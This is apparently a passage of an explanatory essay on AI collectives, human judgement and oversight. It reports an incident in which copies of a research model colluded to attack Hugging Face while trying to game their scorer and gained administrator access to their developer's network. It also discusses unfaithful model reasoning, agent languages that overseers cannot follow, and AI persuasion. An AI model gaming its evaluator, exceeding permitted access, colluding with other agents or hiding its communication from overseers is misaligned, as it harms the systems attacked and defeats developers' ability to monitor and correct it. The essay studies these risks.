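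Ananthaswamy cites the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who argued in 1986 that a mind is a society of small processes, none of which has a mind. He says he isn't equating the incident with Minsky's theory, but he thinks termites should give us pause, since insects a few millimetres long build nests six or seven metres high. The plainest description is that the agents were many copies of the same program pursuing the same kind of score.

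| Description | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| One mind (Krueger) | The board served as a shared memory, and over 90 per cent of 533 active agents joined the attack | Agents quarrelled, refused requests and weighed up their own chances |
| A tribe (Morris) | Agents followed customs, made sacrifices and handed work to successors | The community was a few days old, and training had encouraged cooperation |
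| A society of simple parts (Minsky) | Together they reached some results that one agent probably couldn't have | Each agent could plan, program and argue on its own |
| Many copies with one kind of goal | About 95 per cent ran on the same model, and nearly all were interested in the scorer | Some helped others at their own expense |

Some mathematics supports Krueger's description. Ananthaswamy cites a study that found simple agents following simple rules, such as bees, can be equivalent to a single larger agent that learns from many environments at once. In a simplified example, a swarm must choose between two nest sites, and site A attracts supporters at twice the rate of site B. If the bees start out evenly divided, the ratio of A's supporters to B's goes from 1:1 to 2:1, then 4:1, then 8:1. A single learner that doubled its odds of choosing A after each trial would go through the same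 sequence.

We can describe the swarm as a single learner or as many bees, and the figures fit both descriptions. But describing it as a single learner doesn't give it a new aim, because every bee needs a good nest too. The equivalence therefore can't show that a group will turn against what its members want.

Morris's description fits the organisation better than the word "swarm" does, but he goes too far in saying that tribal behaviour emerged "spontaneously". One of his examples is the identity badges the agents introduced to prevent impersonation. By the end of 13 July, METR had found at least 19 of about 1,200 agents using them. At that point the badges were closer to a proposal than an institution, although a later group of agents found the board and took up the practice.

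The agents were copies with the same kind of goal, which explains most of what happened, including some things that look like signs of a group mind. The investigators were surprised that agents immediately understood very short messages, and suggest that instances of the same model working on similar tasks share a lot of context without exchanging it. The agents trusted each other readily, as Sotala had predicted copies of one person would, and METR noticed hardly any agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

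Parts of the collective come close to a group agent in List and Pettit's sense. The team that lost its file keeper had a rule about who could act, a way to object and a precedent to follow. The collective as a whole had no procedure for settling what it believed, and it relied heavily on a few coordinators, which counts against it on Huebner's test. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators don't know. By then, the attack's eleven most important coordinators had all gone. The attack soon faded, having produced nothing useful about the scorer.

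Describing the network as a set of copies isn't especially reassuring. If the same flaw makes each of a thousand copies willing to break the rules, they can do a lot of damage without a group mind directing them.

### Moltbook

Earlier in 2026, many people thought they had seen a machine society on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and humans are supposed only to watch. An opinion column in The Blaze recalls that more than a million agents joined within days. Some posts called for the elimination of humanity, and others set up a mock religion with its own commandments. People posing as AI later turned out to have written the most persuasive and best-structured posts. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people ran some 1.5 million registered agents.

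People could have written a Moltbook manifesto, but there is much better evidence that agents wrote the Hugging Face messages. METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the recorded action that had posted each one. It concluded that the agents whose records it held were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

Moltbook also shows that dramatic language is weak evidence of an agent's aims. Language models are trained on many stories about hive minds and robot uprisings, so an agent that writes about "the collective" may only be repeating the language of those stories. What agents do when they have to give something up is better evidence, so the abandoned runs are more informative than the excited messages.

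### Research on groups of agents

Researchers had considered this kind of problem before July. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes three ways groups of AI systems can fail. Systems with compatible goals may fail to coordinate, systems with different goals may come into conflict, and systems may cooperate when people don't want them to. The report calls this third failure collusion, and the July incident was a clear case of it.

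Collusion doesn't require a common plan. In simulations published in 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple pricing programs compete with each other. Without communicating, the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival that undercut them. Customers pay more as a result, although no program has the aim of running a cartel.

Hammond and colleagues also warn of "emergent agency", in which a group acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has. The incident gives some support for new abilities. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar skill would probably have missed, even with a lot of time. For example, when an agent ended its own run to see what happened, only the others could learn from it. There is much less evidence of new goals. Even so, developers can't establish that a thousand agents are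 safe by testing one of them alone.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, develops the point about abilities. They think general intelligence could first appear as a patchwork of narrower agents, rather than as the single very capable system that safety researchers have mostly worried about. One agent might find the data, another analyse them and a third write the report. They suggest that these agents should deal with each other in controlled markets, where each has an identity and a reputation, and where automatic brakes halt activity that gets out of control.

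The July agents fit this picture only in part, because they were nearly identical and took on different roles without having different skills. The remedy of a controlled market can restrain agents that trade in it, but these agents built their own meeting place in a service that OpenAI had provided for something else. The market's operators would therefore also have to watch for dealings outside it.

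### Whether people can stop a collective

OpenAI did stop the agents. On 20 July it found evidence that they had carried out the attack, and it blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work involving that family of research models, and it shut down one remaining version on 29 July. The agents ran on the company's computers, and nobody depended on their work.

But OpenAI acted late. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, staff had traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. Hugging Face cut off the attacking agents on 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised the agents were its own. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network. This was arguably more alarming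 than the attack on Hugging Face, because a developer's power to switch agents off depends on its control of the machines they run on.

OpenAI had switched off some of its normal safeguards to measure what the models could do. In its later tests, the instructions and software it uses in its products could make the models more than 100 times less likely to break into systems they weren't supposed to access. These results are preliminary and may not hold outside the company's own tests. Such safeguards also would not help against someone who deliberately ran a collective without them.

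Experts disagree about how significant the incident is. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told CBS News that he is confident people can keep control of AI. Matt Chessen of RAND, a research organisation, told CBS that the agents' capabilities already exceed people's ability to monitor them. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one we get.

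To dominate or eliminate humanity, a collective would need much more than these agents had. Its aim would have to outlast a test, and it would need computers that people couldn't switch off and a supply of electricity and spare parts that didn't depend on human workers. The July agents never found the general way to cheat that they were looking for. But they didn't need to be hostile to Hugging Face to attack it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part, but most joined because the company might have information they could use. A more capable collective could harm people in the same way, while pursuing an aim that had nothing to do with them.

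Switching agents off will also become harder as people rely on them. A hospital that used groups of agents to coordinate admissions, for example, could not stop them all at once without harming patients. In Critch's third story, governments leave the production web running for a similar reason. A company would usually decide whether to switch the agents off, and a company is a group agent in List and Pettit's sense, with aims of its own. Common Dreams argues that the corporations racing to build AI are the collective people should worry about most. OpenAI lost a test and a research model by shutting these agents down, and a company whose income depended on its agents would have a stronger reason to wait.

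## Whether connection weakens independent judgement

People have to notice that a collective is doing harm before they can switch it off, and those who get most of their information and advice from it may be slow to notice. Critics of the global brain fear that connected people will stop thinking for themselves. Its supporters have just as much reason to worry, because they expect the collective to be wiser than its members, and it can't be much wiser if its members all make the same mistakes.

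### Errors that cancel out

Suppose ten people guess the weight of a pig, and each is typically off by 10 kilograms. If their errors are independent, some guess too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel out and the average is typically off by 10 ÷ √10, or about 3.2 kilograms. If all ten repeated the guess of one farmer who was off by 10 kilograms, the average would also be off by 10 kilograms.

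Most groups lie somewhere in between. Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For n people:

typical error of the average = 10 × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

| Correlation between errors | Average of 10 people is off by | Average of 1,000 people is off by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand people do no better than ten independent ones. A global brain with billions of members would gain very little from its size if their errors were even slightly correlated.

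However, people can become more alike without the group becoming less accurate. For any set of guesses, the following holds exactly:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − diversity

Diversity here means the average squared distance of the guesses from their own average. Suppose the pig weighs 100 kilograms and two people guess 90 and 130. The average guess is 110, so its squared error is 100. The individuals' squared errors average 500, and diversity is 400. After hearing each other's guesses, the two people move to 105 and 115. Diversity falls to 25 and the individuals' average squared error falls to 125, but the average guess is still 110, so its squared error is still 100.

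Both people have come closer to the truth, and the group's estimate is no worse. But anyone who relies on the range of their opinions loses information. A farmer who heard estimates of 90 and 130 would have considered 100 quite possible, but one who heard 105 and 115 might rule it out.

### Experiments on social influence

Something similar happened to students in Zurich. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which 144 students, in groups of 12, answered six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006 (the answer is 198). They answered each question five times. Between answers, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everybody's answers for another two, and nothing for the rest. They earned money for answers close to the truth, but not for agreeing.

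When students could see what others thought, their answers converged, but the group's error hardly changed. The truth ended up closer to the edge of the range of answers, as in the example of the pig. The students also became more confident, apparently because they took their agreement as evidence that they were right, although much of it came from copying each other.

*Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports a later experiment with a more encouraging result. Participants in online networks of 40 estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, then revised their estimates after seeing those of the people they were connected to. A control group saw nobody else's answers. In some networks everyone had the same number of connections, and in others one central person was connected to everybody. The equal networks became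 more accurate. In the centralised ones, the result depended on the central person, and the group was as likely to get worse as to get better.

To explain the improvement, Becker and colleagues used a simple model in which people mix their own guess with the average guess of their neighbours. Suppose the right answer is 100, Maria says 90 and Tom says 150, so their average is 120. If each gives both guesses equal weight, they both move to 120 and the average does not change. If Maria gives her own guess a weight of 80 per cent and Tom gives his 50 per cent, she moves to 102 and he moves to 120, which lowers the average to 111. If the weights are swapped, the average rises to 129. The group improves when the people closest to the truth change their minds least, which was usually the case in the equal networks.

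### What decides between the two results

Influence doesn't always help a group, even when nobody dominates it. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key property of a network in determining whether influence helps. But centralisation can't explain why the Zurich groups failed to improve, because everyone in them received the same information about everyone else and no member was dominant.

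In his 2018 dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement in the group's accuracy. He also cites a reanalysis that found the students' individual answers had become more accurate. By the equation above, this must happen whenever diversity falls and the group's error stays the same. So the two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest.

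The effect of social influence also depends on the kind of question. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that equal influence works better when the first guesses are spread fairly evenly, while concentrated influence tends to work better when a few guesses are far too high. For example, suppose 49 people correctly guess 100, and one person confuses metres with kilometres and writes 100,000. The average is 2,098. If the guess of one person picked at random makes up a third of the result and the average makes up the rest, there is a 98 per cent chance that this person guessed 100, which lowers the result to about 1,432.

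That estimate is still very inaccurate. Using the middle guess instead of the average would give exactly 100, without giving anyone extra influence. The reanalysis therefore supports combining opinions carefully more than it supports putting somebody in charge.

All of these experiments used questions with a correct numerical answer, and nobody had a reason to mislead the others. In politics, many questions have no such answer, and some people do have reasons to mislead. Lorenz and colleagues expected people to follow each other even more on matters of opinion. Influence on social media also depends on fame and on what the platform displays, neither of which has much to do with being right.

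### One adviser for everyone

A chatbot that advises hundreds of millions of people is like the person at the centre of Becker's centralised network. Unlike that person, it is right more often than most of the people who consult it, at least on many subjects. It therefore makes sense to consult it, but doing so can still make the group's judgement worse.

Suppose ten people are each typically off by 10, independently of each other, and an AI is typically off by 5 for reasons unrelated to theirs.

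| What each person does | One person is off by | The group's average is off by |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on their own judgement | 10 | 3.2 |
| Copies the AI | 5 | 5 |
| Takes the midpoint between the two | 5.6 | 3.0 |

Anyone who copies the AI halves their own error, but if everyone copies it, the group does worse than it did without the AI. If everyone takes the midpoint between their own estimate and the AI's, each person does almost as well as by copying, and the group does better than it would by copying or without the AI. So connection to a good adviser need not weaken a group if people also form their own views. Doing so takes more effort than copying, however, and gains them nothing personally in this example.

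People could also avoid sharing one error by consulting different AI systems, provided those systems err in different ways. But Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different language models give very similar answers. They tested more than 70 models on 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. A program scored how close the answers were in meaning, where 1 meant practically identical. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, a Chinese model and an American one both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

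The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that answers from 25 models formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), but found only one dominant metaphor, the river, in 80.5 per cent of answers, along with many rarer ones, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

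One dominant metaphor is hardly more reassuring than two, but Schaeffer and colleagues' other criticism is stronger. Jiang and colleagues compared the similarity scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. But two answers to the same request can score highly even if they express different ideas, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of such pairs scored above 0.8. The original answers passed that mark two to three times as often, so this doesn't explain all of the similarity. However, nobody asked a comparable group of people for their metaphors, and people have long compared time to a river, as Marcus Aurelius did in the second century. Schaeffer and colleagues also made the answers more varied just by changing the prompt.

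Shared mistakes among models matter more for accuracy than a shared taste in metaphors. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Asking a second chatbot is therefore a less reliable check on the first than it seems.

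### Whether the users become alike

Similar answers from machines affect human judgement only if people adopt them. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested this in 2024 by having about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from an AI. Readers rated the assisted stories as better and more creative on average, which gave each writer a reason to accept the help, but the assisted stories resembled each other more than the unassisted ones did.

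In 2025, Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues had 118 people in India and the United States write about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions for how to continue. The suggestions made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'. This is more worrying than a general loss of variety, because most of the change was in the Indians' writing.

But AI doesn't always make people more alike. In another study from 2025, Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues showed more than 800 people a set of ideas for using everyday objects, then asked for an idea of their own. When many of the examples came from an AI, the participants' ideas were more varied as a group, but individually no more creative. One explanation for the difference is that these participants still had to come up with an idea themselves, while the Indian writers could accept a suggestion by pressing a key.

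Writing assistants can affect opinions too. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write about whether social media is good for society, with an AI that favoured one side. The participants wrote more in favour of that side, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had shifted towards it. In later experiments led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, warning people that the assistant was biased did little to prevent this. Both teams biased the assistant deliberately, so their results show what a company could do rather than what ordinary assistants are doing. Most of the writers didn't notice the influence, which makes it hard for them to object.

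### How often chatbots take over people's judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how people use AI outside experiments. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. For each conversation, they rated three ways it might leave the user less in charge of their life as none, mild, moderate or severe: the user might come to believe something false, let the AI decide what is right or wrong, or let it make personal decisions for them.

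| What the user might lose | What counts as severe | Share of conversations rated severe | Share with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate view of reality | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Their own value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 0.01% to 0.1% | None detected |
| Actions that fit their values | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

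The most common severe problem occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe, compared with under 1 per cent of those in which people wrote software. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to someone they were attracted to, and the AI told them the exact words and emojis to use and how many hours to wait before replying. Some later regretted sending such messages and said things like "it wasn't me".

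These figures are rough. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and its models did the rating. When people checked a sample, over 95 per cent of the models' ratings were within one level of the human ratings. But on a four-level scale, a rater who called everything mild would be within one level in every case that wasn't severe, so this check shows little about how well the models rated severe cases. Harm was probably more common than the signs of it suggest, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it.

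The users' reactions may matter more than the rates. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, they gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk. Heylighen expected a global brain to serve people because it would respond to what they wanted, as a market does. If people like being told that they are right or being told what to do, that kind of feedback will push a system towards taking over more of their judgement. Companies have long used such ratings to train their chatbots. Sharma and colleagues also tested a program that scores answers for training, and it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer that left the user less in charge.

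### AI that out-argues experts

An AI can also persuade people who never asked it for advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. Half the conversations took 14 minutes or less. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for weeks and could win £1,000.

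Ordinary members of the public moved people by 4.7 points, the debaters by 8.3 and the AI by about 12.9, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

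The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Earlier work by Hackenburg and others, reviewed in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), also found that giving people many facts persuaded them more than tailoring the message to them.

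This makes the result harder to interpret as a loss of autonomy. Someone who changes their mind because they have learned something is using their judgement. But six messages from the AI contain over 1,700 words, more than most people would check in a quarter of an hour. In the earlier work, the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. Even if every claim were true, an AI that presented only one side to millions of people would leave them all with the same gaps in their knowledge.

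The participants heard from only one persuader in each conversation. In an election, several parties could use AI, and their efforts might largely cancel out, as independent errors do. The danger is greater if one side has much better AI, or if most people discuss politics with the same chatbot and it leans one way.

### Delegation and lost autonomy

Relying on someone else isn't in itself a loss of autonomy. A person who pays an accountant to do their taxes may have more time for things they care about. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about satellite navigation, which lets people go where they want even though few can still steer by the stars. In their view, deferring to an AI is harmful only if it leaves a person with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their own values.

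This standard is sensible for a single conversation but too lenient for a lifetime. An AI that always chose what its user would have chosen would do no harm by the standard of Sharma and colleagues, yet after twenty years the user might be unable to choose without it, or to notice if it started choosing badly. Autonomy includes being able to refuse, and people can lose an ability while everything is going well. It therefore matters whether someone who delegates a task could still tell if the result was wrong, and could take the task back. The users who regretted their messages could at least tell that something was wrong.

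### The case that assistance makes people more autonomous

A defender of AI assistance would say that people on their own were never very independent. Most tenants can't afford a lawyer to explain their lease, so they sign whatever the landlord gives them. A tenant who understands the lease with an assistant's help can refuse it. Principia Cybernetica Web predicted a network that would always be available to "enhance and extend your own thinking", and the defender would say a good assistant does this. Casey Harrell can speak up for himself only because an implant turns his attempted speech into text.

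There is good evidence for this view. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, about 2,200 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI that answered their particular arguments. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later. An AI's power to persuade can therefore also correct people's mistakes, though the researchers had instructed this one to argue against the theory.

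The history of Go is even more encouraging. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. After AI began to beat the best players in 2016, professionals made better decisions and played more moves that nobody had tried before. Much of the improvement came in positions where they had departed from earlier play, so they weren't just copying the machine. Players can't consult an AI during a serious game, so they have to understand what they learn from it.

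Other people may learn less from AI. The debaters in Hackenburg's experiments spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, but this made no statistically significant difference to how persuasive they were. In a study of nearly a thousand Turkish school students, published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did much better while they had it, but did 17 per cent worse in an exam without it than students who had practised without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

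These results favour assistants that leave some of the thinking to people. Such assistants may be hard to sell. The Turkish students who used the ordinary chatbot didn't realise that they had learned less, and Claude's users tended to approve of conversations that left them less in charge.

### Effects over years

Most of this evidence covers minutes or weeks. Lorenz's students revised their answers within a single session, and Hackenburg's participants talked to the AI for about 15 minutes. Sharma and colleagues saw individual conversations, so they couldn't follow a person's requests for advice over time. In the conversations that users rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This could be because people were growing more dependent or because different people had started leaving ratings.

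A Polish study from 2025 suggests that longer use of AI might weaken people's unaided judgement. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22 per cent a few months afterwards. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI, but the study wasn't randomised, and their workload had also increased.

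To find out how years of AI assistance affect independent judgement, researchers would have to assign some people to use AI and others to go without it, then test both groups without it. The group without AI would still read news and talk to friends that AI had influenced. As more jobs and schools require AI, researchers will also find fewer people willing to join that group.

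## Whether people outside could follow its decisions

Even people who still think for themselves can't judge a decision they can't follow. Principia Cybernetica Web says that a global brain's decisions would be too complex for any one person to understand, but that no particular conclusion would be a mystery. Anyone could ask for the reasons behind a recommendation, though the list would grow too long for a human brain to take in. Heylighen suggests that the system cut the list to the main factors, and he adds that most people already live fairly contentedly in a society nobody fully understands.

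### What a short explanation leaves out

A short list of reasons explains a decision only if a few factors determined it. Imagine a bank whose program scores loan applicants on 100 factors and approves those whose total is above zero. Three factors each add 20 points to one woman's score, and the other 97 each subtract 1. Her total is 60 − 97 = −37, so the bank rejects her. If the bank tells her which three factors weighed most, all three will be reasons to approve the loan. It could tell her that many small things counted against her, which is true but gives her nothing to dispute or correct.

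A machine's written reasoning may also leave out what decided its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Both models are now old, but OpenAI has reported that its newest model's reasoning became harder to monitor.

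People give false reasons too. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had chosen among four identical pairs of stockings. Most picked one of the two pairs on the right, but nobody gave the position as a reason. A stated reason is weak evidence whoever gives it, and courts compare it with documents and other testimony. Outsiders could check a collective's reasons this way only if it kept records that somebody could read.

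### Knowledge spread over a team

People get by in a society they don't fully understand because they can ask somebody, such as a pharmacist or an accountant, who knows the relevant part. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "distributed comprehension" for what a group understands together although no member understands the whole. In 2015, for example, physicists published a measurement of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper with 5,154 authors. Probably none of them could have explained every part of the detectors and the analysis, but a sceptic with a question about one part could have found an author who knew the answer.

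Knowledge divided among specialists can have gaps where the parts meet. Twenty specialists can cover a system with 20 parts, but 190 pairs of parts (20 × 19 ÷ 2) might affect each other. In 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter even though each team understood its own part, because one team's software gave thruster data in pound-force seconds and another's read them as newton-seconds.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes making distributed comprehension a condition for developing advanced AI. Independent experts would pick a piece of a company's research and question the people responsible for it, as examiners question a doctoral student. Different people could explain different parts, but someone would have to explain each important aspect without help from AI. If nobody could, the company would have to pause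 any release that depended on the work. If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17).

The audit is only a proposal, and it doesn't require a team to explain why an advanced model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry fully can. A team could pass and still be unable to answer the question an outsider would most want to ask. But researchers are also losing touch with things they could understand if they looked, and the audit could catch this more ordinary problem. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Once nobody on a team knows how a part works, the team can't explain it to outsiders.

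### Code that nobody read

The most detailed figures on this come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at an ordinary software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reads before they take effect. Ten months later, their output had nearly doubled, and AI was writing about 90 per cent of the changes. The company as a whole was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

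| Share of changes | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

On these figures, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before (3.1 × 68 ÷ 89), but the number of changes no person reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11).

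He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise. This is some evidence that people don't need to read everything, but it comes from one company, and the measures would miss faults that build up slowly. Nobody there seems to have decided that people should understand less of the code, but each approval without a comment saved a busy reviewer some time.

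Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when a person and an AI wrote a change together, developers usually closed it without explicit review. Reviewing AI-written code may also take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code, although He and colleagues found no such difference.

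### Agents with their own words

It is easier to read what a large group of agents writes than to know what the agents mean. Some people claim that nobody could follow such a group, but this exaggerates the difficulty of the reading. At a minute each, the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face incident would take one person nearly 1,170 hours to read, so about 30 people working eight-hour days could have kept up.

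Emergence, an AI laboratory in New York, watched eight small populations of agents for days and weeks. Agents invented expressions without being told to or rewarded for it, and other agents adopted them, as the network scientist Andrea Baronchelli (2026) explains in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. "Cold hands" meant independent reviewers, and agents used "the ledger remembers" to warn that past actions would count against an agent. They used the second phrase more than 5,000 times, according to the blog post *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (SmarterArticles, 2026).

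*AI agenti si při komunikaci tvoří vlastní zkratky, kterým vědci často nerozumí*, a report by the Czech public broadcaster's ČT24, quotes an agent on "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The researchers took this to mean that three independent reviewers had checked a paper and made it more accurate. Another agent's remark about "a valve that can't be ghosted" is harder to understand.

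Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) shows how the press presented this. SmarterArticles is right to object to such headlines, because the agents were using English words, and someone who reads enough of the conversation can work out what many of them mean. But an overseer may not have time to do that before having to act. The linguist Niall Curry, quoted by the Greek news site Enikos, thinks the agents were probably saving computing costs and time, and worries that people who can't understand the exchanges can't be sure what the agents have done.

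A dictionary of agents' slang might also go out of date quickly. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) compared eight weeks of posts on Moltbook with nearly two decades of posts on a Taiwanese bulletin board, and found that the agents' words stayed in use without their meanings becoming fixed.

In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents handled a simulated emergency in which each had different information and a limit on messaging. When they could also discuss afterwards how things had gone, some of the more capable models developed new, non-English languages that people found inscrutable. These languages had grammatical rules, and new agents could learn them.

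If agents can learn such a language, one of them could presumably translate it for people. An overseer could test the translation by giving another agent only the translated messages and seeing whether it did the task as well as it did with the originals. However, the test would not reveal omissions that did not affect that task, such as leaving out a plan for later.

Developers have some influence over how readable these languages are. In an early experiment described in OpenAI's *Learning to communicate*, agents that had to invent a language produced a kind of Morse code that was hard to decipher. When the researchers added a small penalty for each utterance, the agents developed a larger vocabulary. In *GlossoGen*, limits on messages helped drive agents away from English, which they already knew. Pressure to be brief can therefore help or harm readability, so developers need to measure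 its effect.

### The threat of algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), written four years before his defence of the hivemind, Danaher argues that opaque decisions can be harmful even when they turn out well. He uses "algocracy" to mean government in which computer programs organise the information behind decisions and so limit how far people can take part in those decisions. People may still hold every office in such a government. He is more concerned with opacity than with privacy, since a government could collect data with everyone's consent and still use them in a way nobody could follow.

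Governments force people to obey, so their decisions need legitimacy, which is the right to exercise that authority. Danaher thinks this depends on both results and procedure. If only results mattered, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. If only procedure mattered, people would have no complaint about a respectful process that regularly led to disaster. From this he builds a short argument:

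1. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and comprehend it.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. So this reliance threatens legitimacy.

He models the argument on David Estlund's case against rule by experts. Estlund held that even if some people know best, they have no right to rule others on grounds that those others can't understand.

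Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon's warehouses, where a program saves space and time by putting each item on whatever shelf has room. The workers know what the system is for, but they can't find anything without it. In his view, such general knowledge isn't enough when a government uses force. If a program picks out a taxpayer for investigation, she should be able to examine the factors that led to her selection. An official's assurance that the program is good at finding tax evaders would not be enough.

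He doubts that people should simply resist such systems. A tax office can use programs to catch evaders its staff would miss, and a well-designed program might be less biased than an official. Human review would help only if the reviewer could interpret the program. If that took an expert, citizens would depend on experts, and Estlund's objection would apply again.

Drugs or implants that raised everyone to the level of the ablest people would narrow the gap between citizens and experts, but even the ablest people may not understand programs that sort billions of pieces of data. Danaher also considers giving each citizen a personal AI to interpret the government's programs, but fears that citizens would come to accept all its output without question. His best hope is laws that restrict governments to programs the ablest people can understand, combined with technology that helps everyone else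 catch up. He admits that the technology may not arrive in time.

The first premise is questionable because it would also count against much of present government. Few voters could explain how a central bank sets interest rates. Danaher replies that relying on experts is a compromise we should overcome if we can. He may be right, but many people accept the compromise because they can challenge decisions they don't fully understand and replace the politicians responsible.

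### Who would be left out

If brains were joined, unaugmented people would have to rely on members to explain the group's thinking, and even a willing member might be unable to explain it. Danaher and Petersen quote the philosopher Paul Churchland, who thought people with linked brains would know each other as the two halves of one brain do, "intimately and efficiently, but not propositionally". Members would find that kind of knowledge hard to put into words for somebody without a link.

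Even augmented people couldn't follow every decision of a global brain or a large agent collective, but those with better machines would get better advice about which decisions to dispute. Danaher similarly argues that data mining mostly benefits those who control large collections of data. Someone who had to compete with augmented people would therefore be at a disadvantage even if neither side understood the system.

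### Four abilities
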